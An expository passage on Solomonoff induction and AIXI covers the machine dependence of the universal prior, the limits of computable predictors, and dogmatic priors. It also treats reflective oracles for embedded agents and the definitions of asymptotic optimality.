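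These results assume that μ is computable. The bound also contains K(μ), which nobody can compute in general. The length of any program for the source is an upper bound on K(μ), but someone who had such a program could use it to predict and wouldn't need Solomonoff's method.

### How much the choice of machine matters

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. But any universal machine can run any other's programs through an interpreter of some fixed length c, so K(μ) differs between the two machines by at most about c bits. A 500-bit interpreter would raise the bound on the total squared error by about 173, whatever the source.

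With little data, the choice of machine can determine the prediction. For example, we can change an ordinary machine so that the one-bit program 0 prints a thousand ones followed by endless zeros, while 1 followed by p does whatever p did before. Every old program becomes one bit longer, which raises the error bound by only 0.35. Suppose the old machine had a 10-bit program for endless ones. After a thousand ones, the new predictor gives a weight of 1/2 to a change to zeros and 1/2,048 to more ones. If we ignore the remaining programs, the probability of another one is about 0.1%. If the next bit is a one, it rules out the one-bit program, and the predictors for the two machines agree from then on.

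A badly chosen machine therefore adds a finite amount of error to the predictions and can't stop the predictor from converging. It can do more damage to an agent that acts on the predictions, such as AIXI, because some actions are irreversible. Genewein and colleagues consider most theoretical results essentially independent of the machine, but warn that the constant can be large for short strings and can matter in practice. This caveat is substantial because all real data are finite. The theory also has no agreed way to pick the right machine.

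### Why no program can be the ideal predictor

For any program that guesses the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence on which it is always wrong. We run the program to get its first guess and make the first bit the opposite. Then we give it that bit as input, get its second guess, and make the second bit the opposite of that guess, and so on forever. This is called a diagonal construction.

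The coin guesser picks whichever side has come up more often, and we can assume it guesses 0 when the counts are equal. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of its guess. It first guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are equal again, so it guesses 0 and the third bit is 1. The result is the simple alternating sequence 101010…, and the program gets every bit of it wrong.

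Any program that guesses the next bit of a sequence will be wrong every time on some computable sequence, because a second program can generate that sequence by running the first and flipping each guess. Solomonoff's predictor makes only finitely many wrong guesses on any computable sequence, so no program can make all the same guesses.

No program can compute all of the ideal predictor's probabilities, even to within 0.1. Suppose one could. We could then use it to build a sequence, making the next bit a 1 whenever the program's probability for a 1 is at most 0.5, and a 0 otherwise. The ideal predictor would never give the actual next bit a probability above 0.6, so its squared error would be at least 0.16 at every step and the total would be infinite. But a program generates this sequence, so by the theorem the total must be finite, which is a contradiction.

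### Approaching the ideal without knowing how close one is

A computer can approximate M(x) from below. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a computable version that counts only programs of up to L bits, runs each for at most s steps, and cuts off the output after n symbols. Raising these limits can only add programs that print x, so the computed weight never falls, and its supremum is M(x). But each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates, so trying every string of up to 1,000 bits would mean running more than 10³⁰¹ of them.

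The predictions are harder to approximate than M, because each is a ratio of two weights that both keep rising. Suppose we have found programs with a weight of 0.03 that continue the data with a 1, and programs with a weight of 0.01 that continue it with a 0. The prediction for a 1 is 75%. Then a 4-bit program that has run for a trillion steps without printing anything prints the data so far, followed by a 0. Its weight of 0.0625 lowers the prediction for a 1 to 29%. Hutter notes that the predictions are therefore computable only in the limit, which means that successive estimates eventually settle but may rise or fall before then.

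No program can determine in every case when the estimates have settled. If a program could always identify a stage at which the current estimate was within 0.1 of its final value, we could run the approximation to that stage and compute the prediction to within 0.1, which the diagonal construction has just shown to be impossible.

We can still put an upper bound on M(x), which is at most 1 minus the total weight of the programs that have already printed something different from x, since those will never count towards it. The uncertainty comes from programs that have not yet printed enough to show whether they count. Some of these will never print anything more, and no general method can identify them, so the upper and lower bounds need not meet. AIXI has the same problem because it plans with the universal prior, and Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls AIXI "only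 asymptotically computable".

### Why computable predictors have no best member

Even among predictors that a computer can run, none is best if we judge them by which sequences they learn. A program learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses on it. Given any program p, let q be the program that runs p and guesses the opposite, and let r follow whichever of p and q has made fewer mistakes so far. Then r learns every sequence that p learns, as well as the diagonal sequence on which p is always wrong, so r is strictly better than p. But r has a diagonal sequence of its own, so we can improve on it in the same way.

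Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no simple program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity n. A program p can't learn its diagonal sequence, which is generated by running p and flipping its guesses. Flipping the guesses takes only a short instruction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Any program that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

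Legg also showed that programs of roughly this size are enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. Writing h down takes about n bits. A predictor with h built in runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed one symbol more than the data contain, and then follows one that agrees with the data so far. Once the data are longer than anything the other programs will ever print, these h programs are exactly the ones that print forever. The predictor discards each one that makes a wrong prediction, so after finitely many mistakes it is following a correct one. Someone has to supply h, because no program could calculate it for every n.

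Legg allowed the predictors unlimited data and computing time, so his result concerns only program length. Simple programs can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a million random bits followed by endless zeros have a complexity of about a million, but a program that always guesses 0 is right from the million-and-first bit on. The theorem is about learning every sequence up to a given complexity, including those built to defeat the predictor. It is much weaker evidence about how complex a program must be to predict the data people care about.

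Bill Hibbard (2011), in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, used this kind of contest to build a scale based on running time instead of program length. A predictor plays against an evader, a program that tries to produce the bit the predictor won't guess. Hibbard arranged the evaders in levels, with more computing time allowed at each level, and measured a predictor by the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. The scale has no top, because someone can write a predictor that masters any given level, and an evader with enough extra time can run that predictor and output the opposite of its guess. The general idea is to grade predictors by how fast the running times of the evaders they defeat can grow. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, separate this idea from the particular list of growth rates in Hibbard's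 earlier paper, which they consider somewhat arbitrary.

No computable predictor is the best when we compare predictors by which sequences they can master, but there is a best average score that computable predictors can approach. Suppose we fix the length of the sequences and average a predictor's performance over all computable sources, with weights of about 2^(−K). Solomonoff's predictor then has the best possible score on the usual measure of prediction loss, and computable predictors can get as close to that score as we like.

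### Training neural networks towards the ideal

The usual measure of loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the symbol that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 6.6 bits. If the training sequences come from many different sources, the predictor with the lowest average loss takes a weighted average of the sources' predictions and updates the weights after each symbol. A network trained on the outputs of random programs should therefore approach Solomonoff's predictor, if it is large enough and the training finds the best settings.

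Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this on five kinds of network, including transformers and LSTMs. Transformers are the design behind current language models. LSTMs are an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The researchers generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. They trained each network on 64 million sequences and then froze its internal settings, so it could learn about a new sequence only by reading it.

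Larger networks predicted better, and all of them did worse on sequences from longer programs, as one would expect from the theory. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on it, calculated from the lengths of the programs that generated the data. Every network had a loss below this bound, but the researchers acknowledge that the bound is loose, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

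Predictions can be compared with an exact optimum for a narrower class of sources, called variable-order Markov sources. In these, the probability of the next bit depends on a limited number of preceding bits, and that number can vary. An efficient algorithm called Context Tree Weighting makes the optimal predictions. The largest transformer matched it on sequences of 256 bits, the length the transformers had trained on, and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the transformers failed badly, while Context Tree Weighting works at any length.

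The researchers also tested the networks trained on random programs on tasks they had not seen, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers gained a little accuracy. Most random programs are poor training material because their output is dull, but the team proved that one can sample programs unevenly without losing universality. In the programming language they used, uneven sampling raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

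Language models train on human text instead of random programs, and some evidence suggests that they too learn general patterns. A predictor can serve as a compressor, because likely symbols need fewer bits to store. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and audio to 21.0%. The specialised formats were less effective, with PNG compressing the images to 61.7% and FLAC the audio to 30.3%. A text-trained transformer with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of the images. Decompressing the files also requires the model, and counting Chinchilla itself brings the total to about 140 times the size of the original data. The result is evidence that a language model can find a broad range of patterns, but these may still be a tiny part of what programs can produce.

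Genewein and colleagues conclude that the gap between neural networks and Solomonoff induction is "still large today" and will never reach zero. They also cite tests in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that Bayesian inference must satisfy on exchangeable data, which is data whose probability doesn't depend on its order.

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied the errors of a predictor whose average loss exceeds the ideal by a small number of bits, η. Averaged over all sources with the usual weights, its total squared error exceeds that of Solomonoff's predictor by at most 0.69η. For a single source μ, however, the excess can be as large as η multiplied by 2^(K(μ)), up to a constant factor, where K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits. If η is 0.001, the average excess is at most 0.0007, but the excess on a source with a complexity of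 30 bits can be around a million. Li and Teng developed the proofs with AI tools and checked them themselves.

The proof places the errors where they hardly affect the average. Take an opening string that has a probability of one in a billion under the universal prior, and suppose the predictor makes ideal predictions everywhere except after this string, where it guesses at random for the next million steps. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, so together they raise the average loss by at most a million divided by a billion, or 0.001 bits. On a source that always starts with this string, all million predictions are useless. KataGo's weakness against the ring attack is similar, since the program played superbly except in a kind of position that rarely came up in its training. Researchers closely follow how a language model's loss on ordinary text falls with scale, but that loss is also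 an average and can conceal such gaps.

Li and Teng's lower bound describes the worst predictor with a given average loss, and training may well produce a better one. The choice of training data can also avoid part of the danger. If a neglected family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the data, the excess error on that family is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was originally. Changing the reference machine is more of a problem, because an interpreter of c bits can multiply the effect of η by 4^c, which is about a million even for a 10-bit interpreter.

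The guarantee also requires η to be finite. If a predictor had a finite η over endless sequences, its total error on every computable source would also be finite, and the diagonal construction shows that no program achieves this. A real network can therefore have such a guarantee only up to a fixed sequence length. The transformers that matched the optimal predictor at 256 bits no longer matched it by 1,024.

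## AIXI as the most intelligent agent

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't affect the sequence it predicts, whereas an agent's actions change what it sees next and what it can still achieve. Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to agents in 2000 with AIXI, which picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the universal prior. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a scale of intelligence on which AIXI gets the highest score.

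### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter took intelligence to mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. An environment includes its rewards, so the same maze with two different prizes counts as two environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent may live forever, so *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) multiplies later rewards by smaller and smaller factors that have a finite sum. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of its shortest program, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

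A toy version with three environments shows what the weights do. At every step, an agent presses Left or Right and earns 0 or 1. The first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. One agent, Always Left, presses Left every time. The other, Switcher, starts with Right and changes buttons whenever a press earns 0.

| Environment | Always Left earns | Switcher earns | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
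|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Left pays | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| B: Right pays | 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| C: a press pays if it differs from the one before | 0 | 1/3 | 1/32 | 1/32 |

On machine 1, A has a 2-bit program, B a 4-bit program and C a 5-bit program. Always Left scores 0.25 and Switcher scores 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/96, or 0.198, so Always Left is more intelligent. On machine 2, A and B both have 3-bit programs. Switcher again scores 0.198, but Always Left drops to 0.125, so the ranking reverses although both agents behave as before. The definition of a universal machine doesn't require mirror images like A and B to have programs of equal length, though machine 2 may look fairer because they do.

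No agent scores exactly 0 or exactly 1 when the sum includes all computable environments, because one environment gives a reward of 1 forever whatever the agent does and another never gives any. Leike and Hutter also point out that scoring as low as possible is as hard as scoring as high as possible. An agent that minimises its reward has to understand its environment just as well as one that maximises it.

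### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI plans by backward induction, like a perfect chess player, except that it averages over what the environment might do instead of assuming the reply that is worst for it. For an agent that lives until step m, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a general formula for the best action, which for AIXI becomes

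aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Each a is an action, each e is a percept (an observation and a reward r), and "arg max" means the action with the highest value. ξ gives the probability of the percepts given a series of actions, averaged over all computable environments with the universal weights. Reading from the left, each "max" is a choice AIXI will make, and each Σ sums over the percepts that might follow it.

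In the toy example, an agent that plans this way on machine 1 presses Left first, because A has the most weight. If it gets a reward, only A remains possible, and the agent presses Left forever. If it doesn't, B and C remain, and B has twice the weight of C. Both reward Right next, so the agent presses Right. On the third press, B rewards Right and C rewards Left, so the agent follows B and presses Right again. After that press, it can tell which environment it is in. It earns 1 in A, 1/2 in B and 3/8 in C, for a total score of 0.293, and no policy can do better with these weights.

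This agent still does worse than Switcher in B, where Switcher earns 1. AIXI's optimality has the same limitation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) states that AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

The proof is short. A policy's weighted average value over many environments equals its value in one combined environment, where an environment is first picked at random according to the weights. AIXI is by definition optimal in this combined environment, so it has the highest average. The theorem therefore adds little to the definition, and the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent depends on whether this average is the right measure of intelligence. More than one policy can fit the definition, since AIXI may break ties between equally good actions in any way.

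AIXI tries an unfamiliar action only when it expects the information to lead to more reward later, and it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it never takes can stay wrong forever. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

Leike and Hutter proved that programs can approach AIXI's score without reaching it. A program can store AIXI's choices for the first k steps in a table and do anything afterwards. With the discounting in the toy example, the first ten actions determine the score to within 1/1,024. If there are four possible percepts, a table for those ten actions needs about 350,000 entries. The proof shows that such a table exists, but no general method can work out AIXI's choices to fill it in.

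### The end of a continuum

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score to place all agents on one scale. They put human-level AI at roughly the performance of a median person on most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. AIXI is the theoretical upper bound of the scale, a level they call Universal AI. They don't use the score literally or say what number a person would get. They argue that a rough idea of the scale is enough to discuss how machines might move up it towards AIXI.

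They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network design and its training procedure, not with a trained language model. AIXI starts with no data, and the score covers its whole lifetime, including the period when it misses rewards because it is still learning. A comparison with a trained model would be fair only if AIXI were first given the same training data. Even then, a more specialised system may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, though AIXI must eventually outperform it as the set grows towards all computable tasks.

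Whether the scale is a continuum depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent's first action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. On a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, every agent that takes the right first action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, with none in between. An agent's intelligence then depends almost entirely on that one arbitrary choice.

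Genewein and colleagues acknowledge several shortcomings of the theory. Besides being incomputable, AIXI can't consider worlds that contain AIXI. Average performance over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for a system meant to be useful in ours. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately give engineers a recipe for an engine. They also write that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice", because it follows from first principles. But those principles don't determine which universal machine to use, and Hutter, one of Genewein's coauthors, had shown with Leike how much this choice can matter.

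### A prior that makes AIXI follow any policy

Changing the universal Turing machine that defines the prior adds only a finite amount of error to Solomonoff's predictions. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Their main construction is the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI expects ruin if it departs from some policy π. This can be any computable policy, including one that always presses Left.

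The construction starts from AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ and adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the policy π. After the first action that departs from π, ν gives reward 0 forever. The new mixture gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is any small positive number. It still includes every computable environment, so it is a legitimate universal mixture.

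Suppose ε is 0.01. While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights, and AIXI remains 99% sure of ν. Departing from π would earn 0 if ν is true and at most 1 if ξ is true, so AIXI values it at less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If π earns 0.02 per step, AIXI will follow it forever and never try the button that would in fact give a reward of 1.

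AIXI is reasoning correctly from its beliefs. A person who is 99% sure that a door leads to permanent ruin has good reason not to open it, and will never find out what is behind it.

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail at very simple tasks. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets one bit in three right. Under this prior, AIXI does no better than π, while random guessing gets half the bits right. With several slot machines to choose from, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, however, it succeeds at prediction, because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, the construction works for every policy, computable or not.

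A second construction, the indifference prior, gives AIXI no reason to prefer any action. Leike and Hutter build a machine that reads the first m bits of each program as instructions to keep or flip each of the agent's first m actions before the environment receives them. All combinations of instructions have equal weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive Left or Right whichever one the agent chooses. The expected rewards over the first m steps therefore don't depend on the agent's actions, and every policy is optimal for an agent with a lifetime of m steps.

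Machines this bad need not be very different from ordinary ones, since the interpreters between them can be short. If ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run every program of the ordinary machine with about seven extra bits. Seven bits raise the bound on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor by only about 2.4, but the same change of machine can determine AIXI's behaviour for as long as π keeps earning a little reward. The ordinary machine needs a description of π to run the dogmatic machine's programs, but that description is short if π is a simple policy such as doing nothing.

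### Rankings that depend on the machine

These constructions can also lower AIXI's Legg-Hutter score. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. If we build AIXI on another machine with a dogmatic prior that favours this policy, AIXI follows it until the remaining discounted rewards are too small to matter. We can therefore bring this AIXI's score on the ordinary machine as close to the minimum as we like.

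We can also keep AIXI the same and change the machine used to score it. Suppose the new machine gives almost all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI's score is then close to 0, while the best possible score is close to 1.

Similarly, for any computable policy, however simple, and any chosen margin, there is a universal machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. Leike and Hutter note that on one such machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

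Pareto optimality avoids the weights altogether, but it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal Turing machine is used, and Leike and Hutter later showed that every other policy is too.

Their proof takes any policy π and a rival that does better than π in some environment. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. We can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes π's action and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't Pareto dominate π. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because it only has to store a finite history and one action. The argument works for every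 policy, so Pareto optimality doesn't rule any out.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining optimality result that was both substantial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine, and called it a "relative theory". They attributed this to discounting, which leaves the agent little time to explore. It has to start earning rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and never collects the evidence that would correct it. AIXI also doesn't become optimal over time in every computable environment.

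### Natural machines, narrower classes and more data

These results show that bad machines exist, but not that an ordinary programming language would be one. Leike and Hutter describe both of their machines as unnatural. The indifference machine, for instance, has no programs of m bits or fewer. If we could say what makes a machine natural, we could exclude the bad ones and keep AIXI as an absolute standard.

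Markus Müller made the best-known attempt in 2010. He treated one universal machine as more likely to simulate another when the interpreter it needs is short. He then looked for a stable distribution over machines that would favour those that are easy to simulate, but found that none exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. The seven-bit example also suggests that this test may accept a dogmatic machine.

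Restricting the class of environments can help. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, and cares about an ever longer future, then planning with a weighted average eventually makes it optimal, whatever its prior. No mistake in these environments has permanent consequences, so the agent never avoids an action for fear of permanent ruin. But the real world contains mistakes that people can't undo, and an agent that rules them out in advance may make one.

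Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the score to tasks of current and future human interest. They warn that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they suggest giving other tasks less weight instead. Weighting tasks is another way of choosing a prior, so the choice is still subjective, but it is easier to debate which tasks matter than which universal machine is natural. Narrowing the class of environments doesn't rescue Pareto optimality as a criterion, because the defending environments in the proof need only a finite number of internal states.

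Genewein and colleagues also suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor or agent on it. No amount of AIXI's own experience under π can refute the dogmatic prior. But a single record of someone departing from π and still earning rewards would refute that particular prior at once, provided the machine was fixed in advance and AIXI treats the record as part of its own history.

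For any finite record, however, there is another machine on which ruin follows only from disobedience after the record ends. We can build it by applying the dogmatic construction to a policy that repeats the recorded actions and then does whatever we like. Someone would have to design this machine to fit the record, so more data protects well against an unlucky choice of machine, but not against an adversary who chooses the machine after seeing the record.

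### How far AIXI is from computable

Like the universal prior, AIXI's mixture ξ is incomputable, but a computer can approximate it from below. Choosing the best action is harder, because AIXI has to compare values that a computer can only approximate. Suppose two actions, Left and Right, have the same value. As the estimates improve, Left may lead by a billionth, then Right by a trillionth, then Left again, so the choice may never settle even though both estimates converge.

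Leike and Hutter studied this problem in a separate 2015 paper. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) report in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that AIXI isn't even computable in the limit. But if we accept actions whose value is within some small ε of the best, a program's successive guesses do eventually settle. In the example, a program that changes its choice only when the other action leads by more than ε/2 stops switching once the estimates are close enough to their final values.

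Wyeth and Hutter write that exact AIXI may be as hard as a level of incomputability called Δ⁰₃, though this is an open question. Problems at this level can need an unending series of guesses even from a computer that is told whether any given program halts. But a computer can approximate from below every environment AIXI considers, so AIXI is less computable than any of them.

### A world that contains AIXI

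AIXI can't consider a world that contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can alter its policy. But a real machine runs on hardware that others can damage or switch off, and its computations use energy from the world it is reasoning about.

The limitation also affects two AIXIs that play a game against each other. Each tries to model the other as part of its environment, but that environment is outside the class it considers. The proof that AIXI's predictions converge assumes that the mixture gives the true environment some weight, a condition called a grain of truth. Here the mixture gives it none, so the two agents may never learn to predict each other.

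Adding the missing policies one at a time doesn't solve the problem. If we add the first player's policy to the second player's hypotheses, the second player's beliefs change, and so does its best policy, which may now be missing from the first player's hypotheses. If we add it there, the first player's best policy changes too, and may again be missing from the second player's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues explain that a solution needs a class of environments that already contains the best agents for that class.

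Reflective oracles make such a class possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself query the same oracle. This looks paradoxical, because a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false.

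The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 half the time, so either answer is acceptable. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently. They used it to define reflective AIXI, whose class of environments includes worlds containing other reflective AIXIs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises earlier approaches in game theory for dividing the world into agents and everything else. With a reflective oracle, agents are computations that can consult the oracle, like other parts of the world.

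Surprisingly, this larger theory may be easier to compute than AIXI. One reflective oracle is computable in the limit, so a program with access to random bits can approximate reflective AIXI better the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has shown this for AIXI itself. They call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but they see its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation. An agent with unlimited computing power has nothing to gain from faster or better software, so it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

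A simpler idea is to let AIXI predict its own actions with the same universal prior it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and show that its predictor can fail in a trivial environment where each percept copies the last action. For some incomputable sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn every deterministic environment.

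Meulemans and colleagues combine this idea with reflective oracles. Their agents consider whole universes, each a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. The researchers prove that a universe containing these agents is in the class the agents consider, provided the rest of the universe is no harder to compute than the agents. Each agent's predictions therefore converge to the truth, including its predictions of the other agents.

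An agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But if the agent thinks the other player is 90% likely to make the same choice it does, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the agent is part of the universe it is predicting, so it shouldn't ignore the evidence its own choice provides.

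They also offer an alternative to the reflective oracle, because that oracle can treat a program that never produces an output as if it had output 0 or 1, which lets arbitrary choices into the agent's predictions. Their oracle answers questions about the universal mixture and leaves such programs out. With this oracle, however, all the agents must share the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though that number can grow over time.

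None of this removes the dogmatic prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents always plan a fixed number of steps ahead, there is a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agents never settle on the policy that is best by their own beliefs, even though the true universe is one of their hypotheses. Being part of the world may make the problem worse. An ordinary AIXI can believe that its environment will punish disobedience. An embedded agent can also take its own disobedience as evidence that it lives in a bad universe, and so never disobey.

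## Agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually

The Legg-Hutter score counts the mistakes an agent makes while it is still learning. Asymptotic optimality is a less demanding ideal, which requires only that the agent eventually acts as well as any agent could from the situation it is in by then, whatever mistakes it made earlier.

### Three versions of the definition

Let Vₜ(π) be the reward that an agent with policy π can expect from step t on, given everything that has happened so far. As before, later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let Vₜ* be the highest value of Vₜ(π) for any policy, including one written by someone who knows the environment. The gap is gₜ = Vₜ* − Vₜ(π). An agent has one of the properties below for a class of environments if it meets that property's condition in every environment in the class.

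| Version | Condition | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | gₜ → 0 with probability 1 | After some time, the agent is always close to optimal |
| Weak | (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n → 0 with probability 1 | Bad spells take up a shrinking share of the agent's time |
| In mean | the expected value of gₜ → 0 | At any late step, the agent is very probably close to optimal |

Suppose one button always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If totals are scaled so that the best possible is 1, one wasted step loses 0.1. An agent that presses the wrong button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has a gap of at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so it isn't strongly optimal. But it is weakly optimal, because its mistakes become so rare that its average gap tends to zero. In the first million steps it makes only 20 mistakes, and its average gap is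 about 0.00002.

Another agent presses the wrong button with probability 1/t at step t. It makes infinitely many mistakes, about 14 of them in the first million steps, but it is strongly optimal because Vₜ averages over the random choices still to come, and the expected loss from them tends to zero. If each random mistake instead starts a run of ten wrong presses, the gap is about 0.6 after the first press of each run. This happens infinitely often, so the agent is no longer strongly optimal. It is still optimal in mean, because the chance that step t falls in such a run is only about 10/t.

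### Why a ruined agent counts as optimal

Suppose Left gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and pressing Right makes the reward 0 forever, whatever the agent presses afterwards. Pressing Right leads into a trap, a situation that an agent can enter but not leave and that reduces its reward forever. If the agent presses Right at the first step, no policy can get any reward after that, so Vₜ* is 0, the gap is 0, and every policy is optimal. An agent that always presses Left also has a gap of 0, but after 1,000 steps it has a total reward of 500, while the trapped agent has none.

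Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined the strong and weak versions and pointed out this flaw. They considered it unavoidable for agents that have to learn in environments where mistakes can be permanent. There could be a second world in which Left is the trap and Right pays 0.5, and a new agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it presses Right first with probability p, it ruins itself with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. Its chance of ruin is therefore at least a half in one of them, so no agent could meet a definition that required it to avoid every trap.

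### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it isn't, and neither is any other agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior. The proof shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example of how this happens. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns "0 forever" a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with 1/4 on the first. Rewards again shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared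 with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores.

Suppose the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets no reward. The chance that the button will ever give a reward is now at most 1/103. With another try, the agent would lose about 0.05 and gain at most about 0.005 on average, so it never tries again.

So if the button never gives a reward, the agent tries it for the last time at some step T. In a world where the button starts giving a reward at step T + 1, the agent has the same experiences and makes the same choices. Stopping was still right given its beliefs, but it gets a reward of 0.5 per step forever when it could get 1, so neither its gap nor its average gap tends to zero.

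### What Lattimore and Hutter proved

Lattimore and Hutter found that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment without randomness, at least if the discounting is computable. Suppose the action Up gives a reward of 0.5 and Down gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing Down three times in a row lowers the discounted average reward by 0.14, so a strongly optimal agent must stop doing this after some time T. We can then build a second environment that is identical until T, after which three Downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every later Down. The agent never discovers this and receives at most 0.5 per step, while always pressing Down would give a discounted average of 0.73.

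Weak optimality lets an agent keep exploring, as long as exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that goes through a list of all computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step n, it also starts a burst of about log n random actions with probability 1/n. With natural logarithms, that makes about 14 bursts and roughly 100 exploratory steps in the first million.

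The bursts grow longer without limit, so they eventually outlast any fixed planning horizon, the stretch of future that contains nearly all the discounted reward. If the agent's model kept making it lose reward on a lasting share of steps, infinitely many bursts would start at such steps. Each would have some fixed chance of taking exactly the actions that prove the model wrong, so one of them eventually would.

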